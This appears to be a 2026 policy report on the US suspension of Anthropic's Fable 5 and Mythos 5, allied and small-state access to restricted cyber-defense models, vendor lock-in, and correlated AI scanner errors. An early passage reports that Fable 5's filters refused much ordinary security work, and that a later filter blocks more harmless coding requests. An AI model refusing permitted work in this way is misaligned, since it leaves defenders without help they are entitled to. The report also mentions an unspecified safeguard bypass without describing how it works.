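Glasswing members were at first unsure which models they had lost. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) implied that Mythos Preview was gone too. But Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some members could still use it, and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that it was one of them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, however, learned that it could no longer take up an earlier invitation.

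Losing Fable 5 affected security teams less than its abilities suggest, because its filters blocked so much security work that professionals joked about them on launch day. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said nobody could give it the whole Linux kernel and ask for every bug. Defenders mainly used it for ordinary programming, including fixing bugs. Mythos 5 was the more serious loss, but only a small number of Glasswing partners had it, and they had been using it for three days.

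Stamos organized an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, counted 54 signatories two days after the order, and the number later passed 100. The signatories, who included Moussouris and Zoom's security chief, argued that Commerce had taken the best models away from defenders while attackers could get similar help from GPT-5.5 or Chinese models.

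This argument is partly self-defeating, because if other models could do the same work, defenders could have used them too, and the order would have harmed them less than the signatories claimed. The signatories can still say that attackers, unlike a bank or a hospital, don't wait for a legal department to approve a new tool. William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, who did not sign the letter, thought the worries about bypassing the models were real but that the abrupt cutoff created chaos.

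Defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and write a test that proves the repair works. Moussouris thought any attempt to block the reported behavior would make the model worse at this. Anthropic's fix partly supports her view. The company trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

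Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government had targeted the wrong problem, because the real shortage is of people who can sort and repair flaws. He is right about the shortage, but it probably also limited the harm from the suspension. Anthropic knew of no fix for most of the flaws it had reported by late May, so maintainers still had many to repair while the new models were offline.

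None of the protests included a measurement of harm. Nobody has published a count of repairs that the suspension delayed, or identified an attack that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have prevented. The exposure formula from earlier gives an idea of the scale. The firm that got access after 4.5 months needed one month to find its flaws and three to repair them, finishing at month 8.5. If attackers arrive at month 6.5, a complete halt of 18 days, or about 0.6 months, would raise its exposure from 2 months to 2.6. The firm approved on the first day would still have none. The calculation overstates the effect, since a real firm would have kept repairing flaws it already knew about and could have searched for others with Opus 4.8.

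The suspension also harmed companies outside security work. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", although it had managed without Fable 5 until June 9 and Anthropic's other models still worked. Other companies had to find out which of their tools used the suspended models automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to check for this, because a sales platform or coding tool that switches to the latest model by default could have sent a foreign employee's request to a controlled one.

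### How access came back

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), the annex listed more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest American firms. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained suspended.

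For a few days, the government chose which defenders could use Mythos 5, a decision Anthropic had been making since April in consultation with officials. The annex let a foreign engineer at a listed company use the model but not an American at an unlisted one, so the arrangement had moved far from its original target.

Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, based on Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future ones. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter warned that Commerce could bring the requirement back if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed.

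Anthropic published its commitments under the settlement the same day. It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and assign staff to help officials test them. It will also tell the government quickly about serious bypasses of its safeguards, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for joint research.

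It also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score four things:

- how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could learn it

The Amazon finding would score low on at least the first of these if, as Anthropic says, other models could do the same. An agreed scale might therefore have ended the June dispute sooner, or at least shown which facts the two sides disagreed about. But the companies that wrote the scale would be scoring their own products, and the government has not promised to follow it.

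Fable 5 returned on July 1. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still talking to the government about restoring Mythos 5 to other domestic and foreign Glasswing partners, so some foreign partners waited longer than 18 days. The published terms don't give customers notice or a say if the government acts again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

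### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced similar limits without receiving an order. Two White House offices asked it to stagger the release of its three GPT-5.6 models, which it had been showing to officials for about a month. On June 26 it opened them to around 20 companies. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the participants' names with the government, but Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving customers one by one.

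OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not one so strict, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI argued that Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and said the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

The request did less damage than the order because OpenAI had not yet released the models, so no defender lost a tool it was using. It also gave outsiders less to challenge in court. Legion could contest a written order, but a company outside the group of 20 would have had to sue over a request that OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI's agreement may not have been entirely voluntary. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now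 knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

### What a defender could know in advance

Before June 12, no published rule indicated that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 might need an export license. The White House had chosen voluntary testing ten days earlier, and the administration had announced in May 2025 that it would drop the previous government's controls on model weights. The day after the shutdown, an official told Axios that no other company's model surpassed Mythos, and that any model at or above its level would have to go through the administration. The official did not say how the government measures that level, and two weeks later the government also restricted GPT-5.6.

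Anthropic had at most a day of private argument and, by its own account, a 90-minute ultimatum. Its customers found out when the models stopped. A software company can't move an automated security scan to another model, test the results and get its lawyers' approval on a Friday night. A few days' warning would have helped, but it would also have given attackers time to use whatever the government feared.

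Customers who depended on the models had fewer ways to challenge the decision than Anthropic, which could apply for licenses and send engineers to Washington. Their only visible option was a lawsuit. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through the interagency process used for license applications, which includes the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that the law did not require that step. Krikorian objected that outsiders could not contest the order's scope or independently check the evidence.

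The argument for acting this way is that officials sometimes have to act before they can explain why. If the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks believed, any delay would have been dangerous, and publishing the details would have taught it to attackers. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warned in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that too much control and too little both have serious consequences, and that nobody has found a permanent technical fix. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that month that the government should be able to block a model that independent testing finds too dangerous.

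Officials could have told defenders much more without revealing the bypass technique. Just Security suggested publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would end the restriction, and whether other models might face the same treatment. Mayer Brown proposed putting models above a stated technical threshold into an existing temporary export-control category for new technologies. BIS could also have restricted only Fable 5, where the bypass was, and left Mythos 5 available to partners it had already accepted. Any of these would have let a bank or software company judge its own risk before the next order.

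Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The June executive order gave agencies until August to set up a process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". That process is classified, so a defender may still not be able to find out how close its model is to the threshold.

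## Smaller states and allies without assured access

The June order treated Canadian and Japanese citizens the same as Chinese citizens. Until then, US allies could assume that their access to Anthropic's best model depended only on the company. Afterwards, they also had to consider whether the US government would let Anthropic keep serving them. Countries with no members in Project Glasswing lost little that month because they had little access to begin with.

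### Access by country

Anthropic didn't name the new members' countries when it expanded Glasswing on June 2. The Financial Times did, and Business Today (2026) repeated its list: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. With the United States, that makes 15, but Anthropic spoke of more than 15, so at least one country is missing. Britain isn't on the list, but its AI Security Institute had been testing Mythos Preview since April.

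All the Five Eyes countries therefore had some kind of access. The list includes only seven of the EU's 27 members, and it omits Poland and Estonia, which both border Russia. It includes no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and no Pacific island state.

A country may be listed as having access even if its government does not. NDTV reported that India had joined a select group of countries with access, but the new members it described were organizations such as critical infrastructure providers. An Indian power company in the program can search its own software for flaws, but its membership doesn't let the Indian government use the model or choose which systems are searched. The tax authority's software stays unexamined unless the government gets its own access.

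Countries without members still get some benefit through their suppliers. Anthropic wrote that most of the new members provide critical infrastructure to many other countries, and that many are vendors whose code governments rely on. A health ministry in Kenya that uses one of those products benefits from the vendor's fixes if it installs them.

By December, any organization could apply to Anthropic's verification program, and Enterprise customers could have Mythos scan their code without joining the program. Being left off the June list therefore matters much less to a company now. Public agencies' access still varies widely by country.

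| Who | Early June 2026 | Latest public information |
|---|---|---|
| US government agencies | Some had Mythos Preview, others were waiting | Verified public-sector teams can use Mythos 5.2 (November) |
| British AI Security Institute | Had tested Mythos Preview | Did not have Mythos 5.1, according to an insider (September) |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Invited, still negotiating | Testing Mythos 5, without 5.1 (September) |
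| Organizations in the 14 listed countries | Some were Glasswing members | Others can apply, subject to Anthropic's checks |
| Organizations elsewhere | No publicly named members | Can apply, subject to the same checks |

The two September entries may be out of date, but Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), which also offered the newest Opus and Sonnet models, covered only the American public sector.

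### The EU's wait for Mythos

The EU pressed for access from the time Mythos appeared in April, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had declined an early invitation to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the European Commission access to a new model in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who was its lead executive in the talks, and started contacting member states.

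Commission officials then traveled to San Francisco to negotiate. Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU agency with access.

Anthropic and the EU still had to settle the terms. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the priority was a framework that guaranteed secure access. According to heise, the talks also covered how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems while European bodies used the model. The EU had good reason to be careful, since the provider could end up with a record of unrepaired flaws in those systems.

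The American order came less than two weeks after the offer, and ENISA learned that it could no longer accept. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA may use the model only for defense.

The order was in force for 18 days, so it can't alone explain the three-month wait. Techzine also blames months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the access. But when the controls ended, Mythos 5 went back only to approved American organizations, so Washington's influence on the delay outlasted the order. Public reports don't show how much each cause contributed to the wait.

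The delay used up much of the advantage Mythos 5 could have given ENISA. The model came out in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that performed about as well in the British institute's attack tests, became available for download in November. An agency that started in June would have had about five months before attackers could freely use a comparable model. ENISA had about two months to search for flaws and get its findings to the organizations that run the affected systems.

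Britain's experience suggests that even a close ally with a strong testing team can't count on getting the newest version of a restricted model. Its institute was among the first organizations outside the United States to test Mythos, but an insider told reporters that it had not received version 5.1. The institute had better access at OpenAI, and by December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards turned off.

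### Canada's warning and the coalition proposed at the G7

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters in Ireland that the suspension was the kind of thing that happens with overreliance on certain models. He accused no one of wrongdoing and said Canada and others would be at fault only if they "don't take the lesson, don't build out and diversify" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*).

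Carney, a former central banker, also compared the situation to the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). Banks were then so closely linked that trouble at a few of them endangered the rest. The comparison fits the breadth of the damage, since one letter switched off two models for customers everywhere, but it fits less well with how the damage spread. A bank that lost Fable 5 in June didn't pass the loss on to other banks, and customers had used the model for only three days. The comparison will fit better if many institutions come to run essential work on the same few models.

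The leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, met that week in Évian-les-Bains, France. At a closed lunch on June 17 with President Trump, President Macron and about a dozen technology executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Canada supported the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum for testing models. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

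On Sunday Canada warned against relying on a few American providers, and on Wednesday it backed a proposed American-led coalition. These positions are compatible because new suppliers take years to build, and a seat in the coalition would give Canada a voice in the meantime. But the reported proposal concerned rules and standards, and nothing in the reports suggests that members would have a guaranteed right to use the models. Five days before Canada backed the coalition, the United States had cut off access for every other member's citizens.

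Anthropic had an interest in the proposal because both of its newest models were offline during the lunch, and agreed rules might make another sudden order less likely. A coalition could also serve smaller members if it had to consult them before restricting a model. Altman's forum would do less for them. A government could learn from test results how dangerous a model is, but its cyber agency would still need access to the model to repair anything with it.

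### What a small agency could do with the model

*The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) links access to models like Mythos with institutional capacity, meaning whether a state's institutions can use them. A government can have either without the other. Britain's institute had the staff to test Mythos as soon as it got access, while a ministry with two security specialists might get a login and have nobody free to check the results.

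Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes states that can evaluate a powerful model before it spreads from those that can only react afterwards. Evaluation requires early access and people who can build realistic tests, and few small states have either. They may also have more security weaknesses to fix. In *AI security risk in Africa*, Timcke writes that weak and uneven digital infrastructure leaves African states vulnerable to AI-powered attacks on critical systems, and that the risks fall hardest on countries with limited technical capacity.

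A national cyber agency with eight employees, three of whom can read code well, would probably get the most from Mythos by using it on software that nobody else will examine, such as a national identity register or a tax system written by a local contractor. The agency could also use the model to investigate break-ins and analyze malware without waiting for a vendor to write a patch. Anthropic lists other uses, including automated threat detection and rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

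The agency would gain little from searching foreign commercial products for vulnerabilities. It can't change those products, so it would have to report each flaw to the vendor and wait for a fix.

If the search of the identity register alone produced 60 findings, checking them would take 120 to 480 hours at Christopher Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report. That is two to eight weeks of work for the three specialists if each can spare 20 hours a week. They would probably need longer, because they didn't write the register and don't know its code as a maintainer would. The contractor would then have to fix the real flaws. If it has gone out of business, the agency may be unable to fix them, and would have to keep the findings secret because they show how to break into the country's identity system.

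Small agencies also need reviewers who know the subject well enough to tell when a model's confident answer is wrong. Anthropic's scanner suggested one patch to curl that would have created the weakness the scanner had reported, and experienced maintainers caught the error. Policy work needs such reviewers too. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) reports a scandal in South Africa in which officials drafted policy with an AI tool that invented material, and its output went unchecked.

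Rwanda has secured access to AI, but commentators disagree about whether its agreement with Anthropic builds local capacity. The three-year agreement covers AI tools, developer access and training in health and education, but not cyber defense. In Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?*, Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance says it is about adoption "rather than building local capacity". The law professor Anupam Chander calls it a positive step in building capacity, but warns Rwanda to make sure that Anthropic doesn't misuse its data.

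For cyber defense, Chander's argument has some force, since people learn to judge a model's findings partly by working through many of them. They need training in how to check findings as well as how to produce them. The other complaint, from Tech Policy Press, is about accountability. It objected that civil society had no standing to review the arrangement and that the terms don't cover what happens to Rwanda's health priorities if Anthropic's commercial strategy changes. The June order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it wouldn't have affected tools that ran on Anthropic's older models, though a broader order could have.

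A small state has to build its staff while it seeks access. It can hire and train people now using public models, and a team that has learned to sort a weaker model's findings will be ready sooner when a stronger one arrives. A state that waits for access before hiring will probably lose most of the head start.

### Access as leverage

A state that depends on a foreign company's model gives that company's government leverage. The US government can grant access to a restricted model, delay it or attach conditions, and did all three in 2026.

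The June 26 letter granted access to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), all of them American organizations. Foreign companies and agencies that wanted the model had to wait for Anthropic to get the US government's agreement, which is partly why ENISA waited so long.

Anthropic had to meet the conditions for lifting the controls, and it also cut off the South Korean telecom company whose possible ties to China worried American officials. A company in an allied country can therefore lose a defensive tool because of an American suspicion that its own government may not share.

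None of the reports on ENISA's delay describes Washington asking Europe for anything in return. Yasmine Abdillahi notes for the Atlantic Council that the order wasn't aimed only at Africa or foreign institutions, since it also locked out some of Anthropic's own staff. The record therefore shows that the United States could use access as leverage, but not that it has bargained with it. That may not reassure the affected governments much. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that the shutoff showed how a foreign government can withdraw access "without recourse", and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* found that reactions abroad centered on fear of an American "kill switch".

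Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department, and one American customer went to court. Abdillahi writes that African governments "were reading the news on Monday morning", three days after the order. Toluwani Akinniyi, a cybersecurity consultant, argued in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay that AI was changing from a commercial technology into a strategic geopolitical asset, and urged African policymakers to treat the order as a wake-up call.

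Open-weight models weaken the threat to withhold access. A state that loses access to Mythos can still use an open-weight model about as good as the best closed models were four to seven months earlier, and no government can switch off a copy the state has already downloaded. Losing access would therefore set the state back roughly half a year in cyber abilities. The threat remains, though, because each new restricted model reopens the gap. A state whose agency has built its procedures around one provider would lose more, since it would also have to rebuild those procedures.

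### Whether allied access serves American interests

Defenders of broad access can reply that allies have little to fear because the United States would hurt itself by holding the models back. American companies put Samsung's and SK Hynix's chips in their products, so a fix to either company's code protects Americans as well as South Koreans. Anthropic chose Glasswing members on similar grounds, considering how many people an attack on their code could harm.

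A refusal could also send customers elsewhere. Abdillahi notes that Chinese firms already supply parts of the AI systems in several African countries, often more cheaply than Western firms, and warns that switching to them would replace one foreign dependence with another. For Washington, the prospect of these countries depending on Chinese firms is a reason not to push them to switch.

The strongest precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, and American companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad or left foreign markets. According to Abdillahi, the restrictions collapsed because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries jointly opposed them, and commercial demand made them too expensive to keep. Open-weight models could make controls on AI similarly hard to enforce.

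Some events of 2026 fit this reply. The controls ended after 18 days, ENISA got access, and American export rules already let companies send intrusion tools to most allied governments without a license. But the June order made no exception for allies, including the Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence with Washington. American organizations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones did. In September neither ENISA nor the British institute had the newest version, and in November the new arrangement for public agencies covered only American ones.

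Shared interests therefore seem to explain why allies get access eventually, but they didn't make it prompt, and a delay of a few months can erase most of a model's advantage. Shared interests also help some countries far more than others. Washington has a direct interest in the security of a South Korean chipmaker but very little in a Rwandan clinic's records system, so the argument from shared interests is weakest for the states with the fewest other options. Stanford FSI suggests that this could change if powerful models spread widely enough to cause serious harm across borders, because governments would then have more reason to care about each other's defenses.

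### Whether middle powers do better together

Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth and influence but much less weight than the United States or China. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises show they are stronger when they work together. Cooperation might get them better terms and earlier warnings, but it wouldn't make them independent, because they would still use models that American or Chinese companies build.

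Chatham House, a British think tank, wants Britain to take the lead on AI. Its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. In December, its *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposed that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to win agreement on global limits that would prevent a loss of control over AI. That plan needs the United States and China, so cooperation among middle powers can only be a first step toward those limits.

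Commentators largely agree that smaller states are weak on their own. The Lowy Institute considers it unrealistic for countries like Australia to compete with the superpowers in every area. Abdillahi writes that African countries that deal separately with Washington and the technology companies negotiate from weakness and accept poor terms. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, recommends new networks of cooperation alongside stronger national abilities, and cites Carney's call for coalitions formed issue by issue.

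The encryption dispute supports Chatham House's case, because the EU won looser rules for its members first and African states benefited later without having shaped the result. The EU's talks with Anthropic also partly support the case. The Commission negotiated for 27 countries, most of which had no publicly named member in Glasswing, and ENISA got a model that few of them could probably have obtained for their own agencies.

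Britain got access to Mythos on its own, months before ENISA did. Its institute could test the model in ways that were useful to Anthropic, so skill may have mattered more than size. India, Japan and South Korea got access largely through companies whose products reach millions of people. Membership in the EU, NATO or the Five Eyes didn't protect anyone from the order.

Cooperation is also hard to maintain when members have different amounts to gain. Germany and France already have organizations in the program, so they have less reason than Estonia to use their political influence on a joint demand. The United States or a provider could also offer the most important members separate deals.

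Abdillahi nevertheless thinks joint negotiation is the most urgent step for African governments. Building continental AI capacity could take five to ten years, while Washington and the companies are deciding about access now. The African Union already has an AI strategy, and 54 states endorsed an African declaration on AI in April 2025. She acknowledges that the union's institutions move slowly. The EU had a full-time executive, a cyber agency and a rival offer from OpenAI, yet it didn't get access until September, when the model's successor was already out. A bloc that negotiates over one named model will probably end up with an old one, so it would do better to ask for whichever version American agencies are using at the time.

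## Vendor lock-in and failures that many defenders share

Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a provider it would otherwise leave. A locked-in defender has to live with its provider's faults, and when many defenders share a provider, one fault can harm all of them at once. Restricted models do have switching costs, but nobody has yet documented a defender that wanted to leave one and couldn't.

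### How lock-in forms

A hypothetical firm that runs computer security for a dozen hospitals and writes its own monitoring software could become tied to Anthropic in six steps. Most of the documented facts below come from the terms Anthropic published in October 2026.

| Step | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The firm gets free credits | Anthropic's credits pay only for Claude | Its engineers learn on Claude and stay when the credits run out |
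| 2. Engineers tune their tools to the model | The same prompt helps some models far more than others | Retuning costs enough to put off a switch |
| 3. The firm gets approval | Each provider runs its own approval program | The firm won't want to repeat the work elsewhere |
| 4. The provider keeps records | Anthropic retains data by default to look for misuse | The firm avoids giving a second company a record of its weaknesses |
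| 5. The firm signs a long contract | Customers with a committed contract have to accept a private offer in their cloud company's marketplace to keep their discount | The discount outweighs a rival's better model |
| 6. The firm serves clients with the model | Anthropic approves firms whose staff use Claude to do security work for clients | The hospitals come to depend on a model they didn't choose |

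The best measurements concern tuning. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran DeepSec, an open-source scanner, on the code of a real but unnamed program. They kept the scanner the same and varied the instructions and background information each model received. Replacing a bare request to look for vulnerabilities with a detailed prompt raised the open-weight model GLM-5.1 from 30.5 confirmed flaws per run to 71.5, but GPT-5.5 only from 80 to 86.5. They then added a map of how the program's functions call one another, which raised the small model Gemma-4-31B from 21 flaws to 25.5 but cut GLM-5.1 from 71.5 to 42.

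Each figure averages only two runs, and a model's count could shift by a third from one run to the next. Even so, a team that tuned its scanner for one model can't expect the same setup to suit another.

Tuning ties a team to a model more than to a company, though. Galea Curmi and Wilde cite XBOW, which uses AI for offensive security testing and had to rewrite its prompts to benefit from Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7. Teams that stay with one company therefore still have to retune at each upgrade, and they can try a rival's model at the same time with little extra effort.

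A defender that switches AI providers has to get approved again, which takes work, because Anthropic's approval doesn't count at OpenAI or Google. Under the October terms, an approved organization that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to link its cloud account to Anthropic's verification website and wait about five business days for Mythos. On one of Google's services, it also had to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and region. A firm that wanted to serve clients had to register each service, confirm six security commitments and name a company officer who signed off. Some of this work carries over, because a firm that has already set up phishing-resistant login and managed devices can show them to another provider.

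The last step spreads the effects furthest. If the hypothetical firm loses its approval, a dozen hospitals that have no contract with Anthropic lose the service at once. Anthropic also lets some coding tools and other apps built on Claude enroll their users in its program, so a hospital's programmers may depend on the model through another company's product.

### Evidence that defenders can switch

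Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer strong models to approved defenders, and a firm can apply to all three. Security tools can also work with many models. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested 24 setups with models from 12 developers in the same scanner, and ran 15 of them through the same program. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, found the most security flaws, averaging 121 per run, compared with 95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76.5 for Anthropic's Opus 5. Each confirmed flaw cost $0.87 with either GLM-5.3 or GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.34 with Opus 5.

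An Anthropic customer could therefore switch for ordinary flaw-hunting and might do better. The result applies less to defenders who need a restricted model, because Galea Curmi and Wilde didn't test Mythos. They also counted flaws in a single program, and the models assigned the severity ratings, which maintainers often found too high. A bank that needs the subtlest flaws in its payment software can't tell from this test whether GLM-5.3 would find them.

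Lock-in is therefore strongest where the models differ most and where approval takes longest. It is weakest for a maintainer or small company that scans its own code with public models.

### One supplier's fault: the CrowdStrike outage

The clearest example of a shared failure in cyber defense came from ordinary security software. CrowdStrike's Falcon watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, which lets it block malicious programs but also means a mistake can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new attack techniques, and on July 19, 2024, one of those files crashed the Windows computers that loaded it.

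CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of attack description with 21 fields. Falcon's own code supplied values for only 20 of them.
2. CrowdStrike's tests and the first files it sent out all put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. Falcon never had to look up the missing value.
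3. The July file asked Falcon to compare the 21st value with something specific. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the file because it also assumed that there were 21 values.
4. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

The CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The damage was far larger than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Reuters' *Fortune 500 firms to see $5.4 billion in CrowdStrike losses* (2024) reports an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft would lose $5.4 billion. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives the average loss as $44 million per company, from $6 million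 for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions on July 19 at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with available data. The researchers detected them because they were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware attacks. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. The scans couldn't prove that Falcon caused each failure, but in one set, which covered connections to patient records, failures rose from an average of six a day to 128 on the day of the update.

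Someone had to repair each crashed computer by hand, so some organizations needed days to recover. By July 29, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike then began sending new files to a small group of machines first and gave customers more control over when and where they receive updates.

The failure of a hosted AI model would usually do less damage. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, its customers lost the use of the tool, but their computers kept running. The danger grows if firms let a model install its own repairs. If the model made the same mistake in the same library for hundreds of firms, it could break all their systems on the same day. Providers also run the models on their own servers, so a change there can reach every customer at once, much as CrowdStrike's files did before the outage.

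### Blind spots

A scanner can also miss a flaw without anyone noticing. Suppose a firm checks software containing 1,000 flaws with two scanners that each miss 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 40 flaws get past both scanners. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 200 get past both, and the second scanner finds nothing new.

Real scanners probably fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the share that both miss is:

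both miss = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, the two scanners together miss 12% of flaws.

Shared mistakes matter more when many firms use the same software. Suppose five firms each scan the same open-source library with a scanner that misses 20% of flaws, and a single report is enough to get a flaw fixed for everyone. If the scanners make unrelated mistakes, about 0.03% of the flaws escape all five. If the firms all use one scanner that makes the same mistakes each time, 20% of the flaws stay in the library, and a sixth firm with that scanner wouldn't help. Every firm remains exposed to those flaws, and the first person to find them with a different tool may be an attacker.

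*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the problem to AI-written code. It argues that if the same kind of model writes, defends and tests a program, a flaw it doesn't detect can get into the code and then pass every check.

#### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two public collections of multiple-choice answers, from 349 and 71 models. In the smaller collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the larger collection, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

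Ross, So and colleagues (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026) tested seven models on 64 stock-trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a stock's price and its true value, then compared what was left. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the leftover variation.

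A majority vote among models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

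Copies of one model make especially similar errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between the errors of ten copies was about 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. If two scanners' misses were that closely correlated, about 15% of flaws in the example above would get past both scanners.

These experiments tested exam questions, trades and forecasts. Finding flaws is different because a defender can collect every scanner's reports and check which flaws are real, whereas a voter has to choose one answer. The comparable figure from the law questions is therefore closer to the 98.4% than to the 84.3%, though the defender has to check more false alarms.

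#### Tests on real flaws

Models overlap less in the security tests than in the tests on general questions. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of their 24 setups twice and confirmed 265 different security flaws. The best setup found 160 (60%) in its two runs. Each of 38 flaws (14%) was found by only one model. Results also varied between runs of the same model, with an average run finding between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the model found in both runs combined. A firm can therefore miss somewhat fewer flaws by scanning twice with one model.

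But the 265 confirmed defects can't include a flaw that every model missed. The researchers' full set of findings included 65 more that none of those 48 runs reported, so all the setups shared some gaps. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) also reports code samples on which every model failed, including models built for security work, and harmless samples that every model flagged. *QuiLL* (2025), which tested older models, reports several known flaws that no model could explain correctly.

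Conventional scanners can cover some of the gaps. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk found that AI models and its own conventional scanner caught different kinds of flaws. The models also shared a false alarm. In all 25 runs on one test program, they reported that mock code was open to a database attack when it only looked vulnerable. Snyk sells the scanner and used the scanner's results as the standard, so the test favors its product.

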